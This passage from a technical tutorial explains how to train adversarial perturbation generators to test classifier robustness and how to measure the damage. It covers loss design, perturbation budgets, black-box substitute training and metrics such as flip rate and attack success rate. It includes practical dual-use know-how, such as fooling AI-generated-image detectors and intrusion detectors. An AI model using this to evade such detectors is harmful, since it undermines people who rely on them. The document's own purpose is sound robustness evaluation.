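where $F_y$ is the raw score of the true class and $F_j$ that of any other class. Training pushes on an input until some wrong class leads by $\kappa$, then stops. A higher $\kappa$ makes the generator work better against other classifiers. Xiao and colleagues used a similar loss for a chosen target class, with $\kappa = 0$, so training stops pushing as soon as that class draws level with its closest rival.

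A loss that stops pushing once the label changes is fine for counting changed labels, but it can understate how far the generator could lower the ROC-AUC. Suppose all the positive cases start at 0.9 and all the negative cases score between 0.1 and 0.3. The generator lowers every positive case to 0.49 but fails to raise any of the negative cases. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets every positive case wrong, but the ROC-AUC is still 1 because every positive case still scores above every negative one. A loss that kept pushing might have lowered the positive cases to 0.05 and the ROC-AUC to 0. Testers who plan to report a drop in AUC should use the cross-entropy of the wrong class or a large margin $\kappa$.

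### How much each part of AdvGAN contributes

Xiao and colleagues tested the parts of their loss on MNIST, a dataset of images of handwritten digits. In every test, no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the chosen wrong class.

| Loss | Success rate |
|---|---|
| $L_{adv}$ plus the plain L2 length of the change | 86.2% |
| $L_{adv}$ plus $L_{hinge}$ | 91.1% |
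| $L_{adv}$ plus $L_{hinge}$ and $L_{GAN}$ | 98.3% |

The hinge improves the result from 86.2% to 91.1% because it ignores changes shorter than $c$. A plain length penalty discourages every change, including those well within the budget.

The discriminator's benefit is harder to explain, because the discriminator only rewards realism. Adding that requirement cannot increase the maximum damage possible within the pixel limit. Either the discriminator made a good solution easier to find, or the full version had better-tuned weights. Xiao and colleagues report one figure for each version and no spread over repeated runs, so some of the gap could also be luck. A tester with a fixed budget should probably train generators with and without a discriminator and keep the more damaging one.

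They also checked realism on larger photographs. Fifty online workers made 500 choices between an original and its altered version, and picked the altered version as more realistic 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. But no pixel had changed by more than 0.01, or about 2.6 steps out of 255. Changes that small are hard to see even without a discriminator, so we can learn little from this result about whether the discriminator was useful.

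AdvGAN's speed advantage was largest against a slow optimisation attack. Trained generators gain less over faster attacks. For example, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, measured a 28-fold speed-up over a recent per-input attack on one detector.

### Baluja and Fischer's two-part loss

The 2017 networks of Baluja and Fischer have no discriminator. Their generator $g$ outputs an altered image $g(x)$, and its training minimises

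$$\beta\, L_2(g(x),\, x) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\ r(f(x), t)\big).$$

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second brings the classifier's output close to a desired output $r$, in which the chosen wrong class $t$ ranks first and the other classes keep their order.

To calculate $r$, the program takes the classifier's output on the original image, sets the probability of $t$ to 1.5 times the highest probability, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a classifier gives an image of a 3 the probabilities 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the target is "7". The program raises the 0.05 to 1.20, and after rescaling the desired output is 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". Keeping "3" in second place encourages the generator to leave the digit mostly as it was. Each generator learns one target class, so Baluja and Fischer trained ten,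 one for each digit.

Their success rate rose sharply as they lowered the weight on size, $\beta$. With one generator design, it was 69.1% at $\beta = 0.010$, 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001, excluding images that the classifier already put in the target class. At the highest $\beta$, the team could not find a single 0 that had successfully become a 1, but they could at the lower values. The digits also became less faithful to the originals as $\beta$ fell.

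Awad and colleagues found much the same trade-off in 2026. Their generator, Tricker, alters AI-generated images so that a detector takes them for real photographs. Its loss has one term for fooling the detector, equal to the negative logarithm of the detector's probability of "real", and another for the typical change per pixel. With a low weight on the second term, the success rate on validation images reached nearly 99% by the third pass through the training data, but with a high weight it levelled off at about 82%. The detector was the same in both cases, so a success rate from this kind of training means little unless the tester also reports how large the changes were.

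### Penalties and hard limits

A size penalty makes the generator find the best compromise, averaged over all inputs, between the damage its changes do and their size. The tester decides how heavily size counts against damage. The penalty doesn't make the generator find the smallest change that fools the classifier.

For example, suppose that fooling the classifier takes a change of length 1 on one input and length 3 on another. Each success lowers the loss by 1, and each unit of length raises it by 0.5. Changing the first input lowers the loss by 0.5, but changing the second raises it by 0.5, so the best generator changes only the first. If each unit of length raises the loss by 0.2 instead, changing either input lowers the loss, so the best generator changes both. Its success rate rises from 50% to 100%, even though the classifier is the same.

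A hinge avoids part of this problem but still doesn't find the smallest change. With $c = 2$, the loss is the same for any change to the first input between lengths 1 and 2. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) gives the size term of the face-recognition attack AdvFaces as $\max(\epsilon, \|G(x)\|_2)$. This equals AdvGAN's hinge plus a constant, so it affects training in the same way and doesn't reward going below $\epsilon$.

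A hard limit is usually better for a robustness test, because it corresponds to a clear question: how much damage can the generator do within this budget? There are several ways to build one in. Baronov and colleagues calculate the change as

$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(G(x)).$$

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so multiplying its output by $\epsilon$ ensures that no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of 0.14, and a raw output of 3 becomes 0.299. Mopuri and colleagues use the same construction, with a limit of 10 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

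After training, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, which moves every value by exactly $\epsilon$ up or down. They cannot do this during training because the sign function is flat almost everywhere, so it has no useful gradient. The switch uses the whole perturbation budget, but it also turns a raw output of 0.01, which tanh would leave as a tiny change, into a full-sized one. A careful tester would try both functions on validation data.

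Another approach lets the generator produce a change of any size and then reduces it to fit the budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes several such generators. *OMG-ATTACK* (2023) rescales each change so that its average size per pixel equals the budget. Unlike an L-infinity limit, this doesn't cap the change to each pixel. With an average of 0.05, a generator could shift a tenth of the pixels by 0.5, half the brightness range, and leave the rest unchanged.

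Soft penalties still make sense when hard limits are awkward to apply. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) searches for a damaging change to an image's compressed code, which a separate network then decodes into pixels. Clipping the pixels and encoding the result again would spoil the structure of the code, and a limit on the code has no simple equivalent in pixels. The attack works on one input at a time, but a trained generator would face the same difficulty. The paper instead penalises only the amount by which each pixel exceeds the budget, averaged over the image and multiplied by 10. If 1% of the pixels exceed the budget by 0.05, this adds 0.005 to the loss, far less than a typical cross-entropy. Anyone who uses such a penalty needs to clip the final images or at least report how far they exceed the budget.

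The tester can train a separate generator at each of several hard limits, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, to learn how large a change the classifier can withstand. If the classifier labels an input correctly at 2/255 but incorrectly at 4/255, a change of 4/255 is enough to fool it on that input. A smaller change may also be enough, since a stronger attack might have succeeded at 2/255. Shrinking the changes made by the 8/255 generator to fit a lower limit is quicker than training another generator, but the resulting attack may be weaker because that generator wasn't trained to make small changes.

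### True labels and predicted labels

$L_{adv}$ can be defined against either the true label or the classifier's prediction on the original input. Xiao and colleagues define success against the true label or a chosen target class, and Baronov and colleagues invert the true label. Mopuri and colleagues attack the prediction. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) uses the prediction on the clean input in place of the true label, which is reasonable for an accurate classifier.

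A generator trained to change the classifier's predictions needs no labels in its training data. However, some of those predictions are usually wrong already, and pushing the classifier away from a wrong answer can lead it to the right one.

Suppose a two-class classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, and a generator can reverse 60% of the predictions it attacks.

| | Attack the prediction | Attack the true label |
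|---|---|---|
| Right answers that become wrong | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong answers that become right | 60 | 0 |
| Accuracy after the attack | 42% | 36% |
| Flip rate (share of all inputs) | 60% | 54% |
| Attack success rate (share of the 900) | 60% | 60% |

Attacking the prediction gives a higher flip rate but does less damage to accuracy. The attack success rate is the same, because it counts only inputs that the classifier originally got right. ROC-AUC also suffers less, because it uses every score, and raising the score of a positive case that the classifier had wrongly scored low improves the ranking. With many classes the effect is smaller, because a classifier pushed away from one wrong class often predicts another.

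Even a generator trained on true labels doesn't receive them when it alters the test set. It has to infer from each input which change would move that input away from its correct class, and it will sometimes move the input toward that class instead, especially when the input is hard to classify. A standard per-input attack doesn't have this problem, because the tester gives it the true label of every test input.

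In a two-class test, the tester can remove this handicap by training one generator to lower the scores of positive cases and another to raise the scores of negative cases. This setup is also realistic for many attackers. A spammer, for example, knows that their own email is spam and only needs a network that makes spam look legitimate. Awad and colleagues train a one-directional generator of this kind on AI-generated images only. They measure how many fakes the detector still catches. A full AUC test would need a second generator for the real photographs.

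### Training with and without access to the classifier

With white-box access, the training program can calculate how each of the generator's weights, written $\theta$, affects the classifier's answer. If $x' = x + G(x)$ is the altered input, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial f} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x'} \cdot \frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta}.$$

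The middle factor describes how the classifier's output responds to each value in its input, and calculating it requires the classifier's internals.

The tester should keep the classifier in evaluation mode while training the generator. Some classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the data that pass through them. In common software, these averages continue to change in training mode even when the weights are frozen. Scoring the classifier on the clean validation set before and after training will reveal any accidental change. The tester should also include the classifier's own preparation steps, such as resizing and cropping, in the generator's training, as Awad and colleagues do for each detector. Otherwise the generator may learn changes that those steps remove.

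With black-box access, the tester can see the classifier's answers but not its gradients. Xiao and colleagues therefore send the target classifier inputs that don't overlap with its training data, train another network to reproduce its outputs, and then train the generator against this copy, which they have full access to.

A copy trained once on clean inputs has an obvious weakness. It may match the target classifier on ordinary images but not on altered ones, because it never saw any. The remedy is to train the copy repeatedly, alternating between two steps:

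1. Hold the copy fixed and improve the generator against it.
2. Send the generator's latest altered inputs to the target classifier, along with the clean ones, and train the copy to match all the answers.

Xiao and colleagues report the following success rates. A, B and C are MNIST classifiers. The others are two sizes of residual network, a standard type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10.

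| Target classifier | Accuracy on clean images | White-box | Copy trained repeatedly | Copy trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 30.7% |
| B | 99.2% | 97.1% | 90.1% | 66.6% |
| C | 99.1% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 99.3% | 81.8% | 13.3% |

Repeated training recovers most of the loss on MNIST and a good part of it on CIFAR-10. The copy trained once does far better against C than against A or B, probably because the team gave it C's architecture. An outsider would not normally know the target's architecture, so 87.3% is optimistic for a black-box attack.

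Baluja and Fischer's results suggest why a copy of the target classifier needs to match it so closely. One of their generators succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier it had trained on, but on only 7.7 to 28.9% against four others that did the same task about equally well. The rate was only 15.7% even against a classifier with the same architecture but different starting weights. When they trained a generator against three classifiers at once, its success rates against the remaining two rose from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. A tester who can't query the target classifier repeatedly can therefore do better by training against several substitutes.

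The choice of loss also matters. Wang and colleagues compared seven generator-based attacks on the same 1,000 images, with changes limited to 16/255 per pixel. They measured the share of all altered images that each of 13 classifiers and defended systems got wrong. Each attack's average across the 13 systems fell between 42.9% and 75.1%. The most successful attack trains its generator to maximise the difference between a classifier's internal responses to the original and altered images, instead of attacking its final answer. Different classifiers may share some internal features even when they combine them differently.

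A developer testing their own classifier should normally use white-box access. Black-box training is useful for estimating what an outsider could do, but low damage may only mean that the generator was trained against a poor copy of the classifier.

### Designs for time series

Much of this also applies to time series, such as heart traces or electricity use. In *An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification Based on AdvGAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained a generator and discriminator against a classifier for time series that record several measurements at once. They raised the attack's success rate on three datasets while keeping the mean squared change similar.

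A discriminator may be more useful for time series than for photographs, because people can spot jagged noise on a smooth curve more easily than in a busy image. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) finds that standard attacks leave obvious marks on time series, and adds a term to the attack that makes the changes look more natural. Baronov and colleagues do not use a discriminator. Some of their altered series look smoother than those from a gradient attack, but others look worse, and they suggest adding a discriminator in future work.

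One of their two other variations applies the generator several times to the same series, with a limit of $\epsilon/T$ on each of $T$ steps, so that it can respond to the effect of its earlier changes. To save memory, training passes gradients through only the last three steps at first, then adds another step in each round. This repeated version had a higher flip rate than the single-pass version in four of nine pairings of dataset and classifier, and a lower one in the other five. On the household power data, for example, it flipped 67% of one classifier's predictions, against 19% for the single pass. On Strawberry, a dataset of food measurements, it flipped 53% of another classifier's predictions, against 97% for the single pass. Since either version can flip far more predictions than the other, it is worth training both.

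The other variation trains the generator to imitate a gradient attack. The tester runs the attack once on the training series and stores the changes it finds. The generator then learns to reproduce those changes by minimising the mean squared difference. This step doesn't use the target classifier, so it takes little compute even if the classifier is huge. Baronov and colleagues describe the original attack's flip rate as an upper limit for a perfect imitator, but an imperfect one can exceed it, and one of their designs did so against two classifiers. Imitation needs plenty of examples. It worked best on Strawberry, which has 613 training series, while the weaker designs did much worse on a dataset with 50.

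Baronov and colleagues also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that a generator falls short of the best possible attack only because its network cannot represent the best changes accurately enough or because training has not found the best weights. A tester with a weak generator can therefore try a different or larger network, or longer or better-tuned training. In their experiments, generators based on PatchTST, a transformer for time series, were the most reliable, and those based on two older designs were consistently the weakest.

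### Splitting the data

The tester needs three sets of data besides the classifier's training data: one to train the generator, a validation set to choose the generator's settings and decide when to stop training, and the final test set. All records from one person should go into the same set. Otherwise the generator may be trained on near-copies of the test inputs.

If there isn't enough other data, the generator can be trained on the classifier's own training examples. Mopuri and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set, used 1,000 others for validation, and tested on 50,000 more. But classifiers tend to be unusually accurate and confident on examples they trained on, so the generator is trained against behavior that differs slightly from the classifier's behavior on new examples.

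The amount of training data can change the result completely. Mopuri and colleagues varied it for one large image classifier and measured the flip rate:

| Training images | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.5% |
| 2,000 | 73.2% |
| 4,000 | 78.2% |
| 10,000 | 87.2% |
| 50,000 | 91.2% |

A generator trained on only 1,000 images would have missed about a third of the flips that a better-trained one found. That generator turns random noise into patterns meant to work on any image, so one that reads each input may need a different amount of data. Awad and colleagues trained theirs on 4,000 images from each image generator and kept 2,000 for evaluation. The best way to check whether there is enough data is to train on half of it and then on all of it. If the generator does more damage when trained on the full set, it would probably benefit from more data.

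The tester should use the final test set only once, after making all other choices. Trying several generators on the test set and reporting the most damaging one overstates the damage, because part of its lead will be luck. On a test set of 180 series, a flip rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, so the best of five equally good generators could easily look several points better than it is. The tester should instead choose the most damaging generator on the validation set, since the purpose is to find a strong attack.

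### When to stop

Mopuri and colleagues stopped training when performance on the 1,000 validation images peaked. They allowed up to 100 passes through the training data, but the generators stopped improving after 60 to 70. Awad and colleagues stopped when the validation loss had not improved for four passes in a row, or after 60 passes, and kept the version with the best validation result. The generator learned to fool the detector within a few passes, but the images kept getting closer to the originals after that.

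When training uses a discriminator, the total loss is a poor guide to when to stop. The discriminator changes throughout training, so a rise in $L_{GAN}$ may mean that the generator has got worse or that the discriminator has got better. It is safer to track the result the tester will report, such as the AUC drop on the validation set, measured after clipping and repairing the altered inputs. The tester trains until the drop has clearly levelled off, then keeps the generator from the pass with the largest drop.

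### Signs of failed training

Failed training rarely produces an error message. The tester should look for these signs on the validation set before moving on:

- The altered inputs do no more damage than random noise of the same size. Either the generator has learned nothing useful or something is blocking the gradient.
- The changes are close to zero. The weight on size or realism is probably too high.
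- The damage is large on the training inputs but small on the validation inputs. The generator has memorised its examples and needs more data or a smaller network.
- The discriminator recognises almost every altered input throughout training. Its feedback may then be of little use to the generator, and the tester can try a weaker discriminator or a lower learning rate for it.
- The attack works until the tester clips, rounds or repairs the output. Those steps need to be part of training, or the generator will rely on changes that they remove.
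- Repeating the training from different random starting weights gives very different results. One run is then not enough, and the tester should keep the run that does the most damage on the validation set.

Another common problem is that the generator makes nearly the same change to every input. Baluja and Fischer trained one generator design on ImageNet to output only a change instead of a whole new image. It added a faint piece of a football to the same corner of every picture, which fooled the classifier on only some of them. *NAT* (2025) reports that generators often produce a single pattern, and gets more variety by training separate generators to disrupt individual neurons inside a classifier.

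The same pattern, added to any image, can still be very damaging. The patterns Mopuri and colleagues found changed between 78 and 96% of predictions across seven classifiers. They added a second loss term to stop the generator from settling on just a few patterns. This term rewards the generator when two different patterns, added to the same image, lead to different classifier outputs.

A generator that ignores its input cannot exploit weaknesses specific to that input, so it may miss some effective attacks. The tester can check for this by applying to each input the change generated for another input of the same class. If the attack works just as well after this swap, the generator is hardly using its input. The tester should then try a different network or loss before drawing any conclusion about the classifier.

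## Comparing predictions on each real input and its perturbed copy

Once the generator has altered the test set, the tester has two predictions for every input, one for the original and one for the altered copy. The simplest comparison, between the total numbers of correct predictions, doesn't show how many individual predictions changed. Suppose the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 originals right and 880 of the copies. The attack may have turned 20 right answers wrong, or it may have turned 60 right answers wrong and accidentally corrected 40 wrong ones. The classifier is much less stable in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to compare the prediction on each copy with the prediction on its original.

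*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes the same point about language models compressed to save memory. A compressed model can score as well as the original while getting different questions right.

### Eight invented pairs

In this table, the score is the probability that a two-class classifier gives to the positive class, and the threshold is 0.5. The last two columns show measures explained below.

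| Pair | True class | Clean score | Perturbed score | Answer | Change in score | Change in margin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.95 | 0.90 | right → right | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Positive | 0.80 | 0.30 | right → wrong | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 | Positive | 0.55 | 0.45 | right → wrong | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | Positive | 0.40 | 0.20 | wrong → wrong | −0.20 | +0.40 | 0.10 |
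| 5 | Negative | 0.10 | 0.40 | right → right | +0.30 | −0.60 | 0.23 |
| 6 | Negative | 0.30 | 0.70 | right → wrong | +0.40 | −0.80 | 0.34 |
| 7 | Negative | 0.60 | 0.40 | wrong → right | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| 8 | Negative | 0.75 | 0.85 | wrong → wrong | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.03 |

Accuracy falls from 5 out of 8 to 3 out of 8. The pairs show that the classifier lost three right answers and gained one.

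### Counting changed answers

Let $\hat y_i$ be the class that the classifier predicts for original input $i$, $\hat y'_i$ its prediction for the altered copy, and $n$ the number of pairs. The flip rate is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y'_i \neq \hat y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four of the eight predictions change, so the flip rate is 50%. The formula doesn't contain the true label, so the tester can use it on unlabelled data. For the same reason, it treats the correction in pair 7 like the damage in pair 2, and a useless classifier that always answers "positive" gets a perfect flip rate of 0. It also misses pair 5, which came close to flipping.

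A table of clean predictions against perturbed ones shows how many predictions flipped from each class to each of the others. Silva and colleagues give one for their intrusion detector, which sorts network traffic into a harmless class and three types of intrusion. One attack flipped 94 of 1,000 predictions. Of these, 59 went from an intrusion to "harmless", 14 went from "harmless" to an intrusion, and 21 went from one type of intrusion to another. Most of the flips would therefore have let intrusions through, which the flip rate of 9.4% doesn't show. The rarest type was also the least stable, with 15 of its 49 predictions flipped.

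The attack success rate brings in the true label $y_i$:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i \text{ and } \hat y'_i \neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]}.$$

The classifier got five originals right but misclassified the perturbed copies of three of them, so the attack success rate is 60%. The formula ignores every input whose original the classifier got wrong. A poor classifier can therefore have a low attack success rate, so the tester should report clean accuracy next to it.

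### How the denominator changes the result

Published success rates don't all use this formula. The eight pairs give a different percentage for each of four common choices:

| What the tester counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that become wrong | The 5 originals classified correctly | 60% |
| Right answers that become wrong | All 8 pairs | 37.5% |
| All wrong answers after the attack | All 8 pairs | 62.5% |
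| All predictions that change | All 8 pairs | 50% |

*SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks the audio input of models that also process video and text, uses the first version so that the model's ordinary mistakes don't inflate the result. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) uses the third version, under which an attack that does nothing has a 10% "success rate" against a classifier with a 10% error rate.

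Similar names can also refer to rates with different denominators. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, calculates its "fooling rate" by dividing by the number of inputs classified correctly before perturbation. Flek and colleagues use "fooling ratio" for the share of all particle collisions whose predicted class changes.

The definition of success can also vary. *Back in Black* (2021) compares two attacks with published success rates of 92.2% and 100% against the same type of ImageNet classifier. These rates don't show which attack is better, because the original experiments had different constraints, such as a limit on the number of queries.

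The choice of denominator matters less when the classifier is almost always correct before the attack. The strongest attack in Silva and colleagues' tests lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%, a drop of 88.0 percentage points, or 88.6% of the original accuracy. The flip rate was 89.2%. Out of 1,000 records, the attack would therefore have made 885 or 886 of the 993 correct predictions wrong and accidentally corrected five or six of the seven wrong ones.

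With several generators, it is best to count an input as a success if any of them fools the classifier on it, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends. Two generators that each succeed on 40% of inputs may together succeed on anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how much their successes overlap.

### Measuring changes in the score

Counts of changed labels depend on the threshold. The mean absolute change in score does not. If $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the scores before and after the attack,

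$$\text{mean absolute change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s'_i - s_i|.$$

This measure is 0.23 for the eight pairs. It includes near misses such as pair 5, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones. A classifier whose scores change at random could have the same value as one whose scores all move in the wrong direction.

The signed change, averaged separately for each true class, adds the direction:

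$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c}(s'_i - s_i),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of inputs in class $c$. The positive cases fall by 0.21 on average and the negative cases rise by 0.15. This is the pattern that lowers ROC-AUC. The classes need separate averages because their movements cancel: over all eight pairs, the mean signed change is only −0.03, as if almost nothing had happened. Changes can also cancel within a class. Pair 7 moves the right way and hides part of the damage to the other negative cases.

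Some generators are trained to change the classifier's scores for only one class. In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics* (2019), a trained network alters particle jets so that a classifier mistakes signal for background. A separate loss for background jets penalizes changes to their scores, since physicists might notice a shift in the background. If such a generator lowered every signal score by 0.4 and left the background scores unchanged, the average drop over equal numbers of both would be only 0.2.

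The margin measures how far a prediction is from flipping. Let $a$ be the class that the classifier predicted for the original, and $P_j(x)$ the probability it gives to class $j$. Then

$$m(x) = P_a(x) - \max_{j \neq a} P_j(x).$$

On the original input, the margin $m$ is the gap between the top two classes. For the altered copy, $a$ stays fixed as the class predicted on the original, so $m$ is negative exactly when the prediction has flipped. In pair 5, $m$ falls from 0.80 to 0.20, so the attack removed three quarters of the margin without flipping the prediction. The mean change in $m$ over the eight pairs is −0.31.

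With two classes, the margin always changes by twice as much as the score, so it adds only whether the change was toward or away from the original prediction. With three or more classes, it also shows how close the second most likely class is. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 have the same top score as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but a margin of 0.05 instead of 0.25. The margin does not show whether the prediction was right. In pair 4, it grows because the classifier has become more confident in a wrong answer.

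### Comparing whole distributions

With many classes, the tester may want to compare all the probabilities at once. Let $P$ be the distribution for the original and $Q$ the one for the copy. Two common measures are the total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |P_j - Q_j|, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{Q_j}.$$

Total variation is the amount of probability moved from some classes to others. With two classes it equals the absolute change in score, so its mean here is again 0.23. The mean KL divergence is 0.17. Neither measure shows whether the label changed. For example, KL is about 0.02 for both pair 1, which kept its label, and pair 3, whose label flipped.

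KL also gives large changes more weight. For small changes, moving twice as much probability doubles total variation but roughly quadruples KL, so a few inputs whose predictions change a lot can dominate the average. Pair 2 alone accounts for 39% of the KL total in the table. If $Q$ gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under $P$, KL is infinite.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared total variation and KL divergence with actual flips in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models. The flip rate was close to the mean total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL tracked flips less reliably across different models and texts. When two copies' flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL was lower for the copy with more flips in 11% of comparisons, while total variation was lower for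 that copy in 1%.

The ratio of flip rate to mean total variation, about 1 under compression, shouldn't be assumed to hold in adversarial tests. Only a drop in margin can cause a flip, and compression raises margins about as often as it lowers them, whereas a generator is trained to lower them. In the invented table, the flip rate is more than twice the mean total variation. Testers who care about flips should count them directly and use total variation to describe how far the probabilities moved.

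(Some papers use a divergence to compare inputs instead of predictions. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports a Jensen–Shannon distance, a relative of KL, below 0.02 in all but one run. It compares the distributions of the input variables before and after the attack, so a low value means that the changes were hard to notice, not that the classifier was stable.)

### Discounting implausible changes

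All these measures give an altered input full weight, however unrealistic the change. AURORA, an open-source tool by Silva and colleagues, instead multiplies an attack's flip rate or success rate by a weight that falls as the changes grow. It measures the distance between a record and its altered copy by combining the straight-line distance over the scaled numerical columns with the number of category columns that differ. Switching a category turns one column off and another on, so it adds 2 to that count.

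The distance at which discounting starts is

$$T = 2C + \sum_{j}|\text{median}(X_j)|,$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. If $x$ is the amount by which the distance exceeds $T$, the weight is

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & x = 0\\ 1 - 0.9\,x/T & 0 < x \le T\\ T/(20x - 10T) & x > T. \end{cases}$$

For the intrusion detector, $T$ was about 4. A distance of 6 gives a weight of 0.55, and a distance of 8 gives 0.1. Past the threshold, AURORA also adds about 0.8 to the distance for each invalid value. The image attack that wrote impossible values into the category columns had a distance of 147, which gives a weight of 0.0014. That weight reduced its flip rate from 81.8% to 0.12%.

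Besides failing to search for valid alternatives, the method gives all of an attack's successes the same weight, because AURORA uses the attack's median distance. An attack with 60% plausible changes and 40% absurd ones would get no discount, but if only 40% were plausible, it could lose nearly all credit for its successes. The threshold is also loose, because it includes $2C$, which lets a record switch all of its categories and still count as fully plausible. The constrained version of the image attack had a median distance of 4.0, the amount that switching both the protocol and the connection state would add, and AURORA did not discount it.

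One published result also contradicts the formula, because the flip rate rises from 9.4% to 10.2% after discounting even though the weight cannot exceed 1. A simpler approach is to check every pair against the rules, then report the flip rate for valid changes and the number of invalid changes separately.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) instead discounts for detection by multiplying the success rate by the share of altered inputs that a detector misses. If an attack succeeds on 60% of inputs and the detector misses a quarter of them, the discounted rate is 15%. This makes sense when the detector is part of the deployed system, but the result then measures the whole system, not the classifier alone.

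### Remaining accuracy at each budget

A single budget gives a single point on a curve. If $d_i$ is the smallest change found that makes the classifier get input $i$ wrong, the accuracy that remains at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i > \epsilon].$$

An input the classifier already gets wrong has $d_i = 0$. Suppose the other five inputs in the table need changes of 1, 4, 6, 10 and 16, in units of 1/255, and the perturbed scores come from a generator with a budget of 8.

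| Budget (in 255ths) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining accuracy | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |

At a budget of 8, the curve is at 25%, although the classifier gets three of the eight altered copies (37.5%) right. The difference comes from pair 7, where the classifier gets the original input wrong but the altered copy right. This pair counts as a failure because an attacker could have left the input unchanged.

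A tester can estimate the curve by training a generator at each of several budgets. If the generator with a budget of 4 fools the classifier on an input but the generator with a budget of 8 doesn't, the classifier still counts as fooled on that input at 8, because the smaller change is also allowed at that budget. Without this rule, the curve could rise as the budget grows.

The curve matters most when comparing classifiers, because two curves can cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers over a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. At the customary L2 budget of 0.5, one classifier kept 71.1% accuracy and another kept 58.9%, but the second did better at larger budgets and had a slightly greater area under its whole curve.

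That area equals the average of the distances $d_i$, which is 4.6/255 for the invented inputs. It can reward robustness that is of no practical use, such as keeping 30% accuracy instead of 20% when the application needs 90%. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, therefore count only the part of the curve where accuracy is above a minimum $\tau$:

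$$\text{EVP} = \int_0^{D_\tau} a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon,$$

where $a(\epsilon)$ is accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ and $D_\tau$ is the budget at which it first falls below $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 70% on CIFAR images, training a classifier against L2 changes of up to 0.5 gave a better result than training against larger ones. The larger changes improved accuracy mainly where it was already below 70%, and reduced it at small budgets.

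Each $d_i$ is only the smallest change that the tester's methods found, whether those are generators or the ensembles of minimum-change attacks that Scionis and colleagues use. More searching can therefore lower the curve but never raise it. If a quick test of a new classifier gives a curve entirely below the one from a thorough test of the old classifier, the tester can reject the new classifier without testing it further.

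### How far an input must move

The distance $d_i$ is also useful for single inputs, because a prediction that flips after a tiny change deserves less trust. Flek and colleagues found this with neutrino events.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, measured distance in the latent space of a generative model rather than in pixels. This is the space of short lists of numbers from which the model produces its output. For handwritten digits, they trained a generator that turns 64 numbers into an image, and a second network, the inverter, that estimates the 64 numbers for a given image. They then tried random points around that estimate, turned each into an image and showed it to the classifier. $\Delta z$ is the distance from the estimate to the nearest point they found that changed the prediction. A small step in this space might thicken a stroke of a digit,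 while changing the pixels directly by the same amount might only add specks.

More accurate classifiers needed larger steps. On 100 digit images, the average step $\Delta z$ was 1.24 for a small random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a neural network with 98.71% accuracy. LeNet needed the larger step on 78 of the 100 images. Three classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 62%, 70% and 89% and average steps of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.26, respectively.

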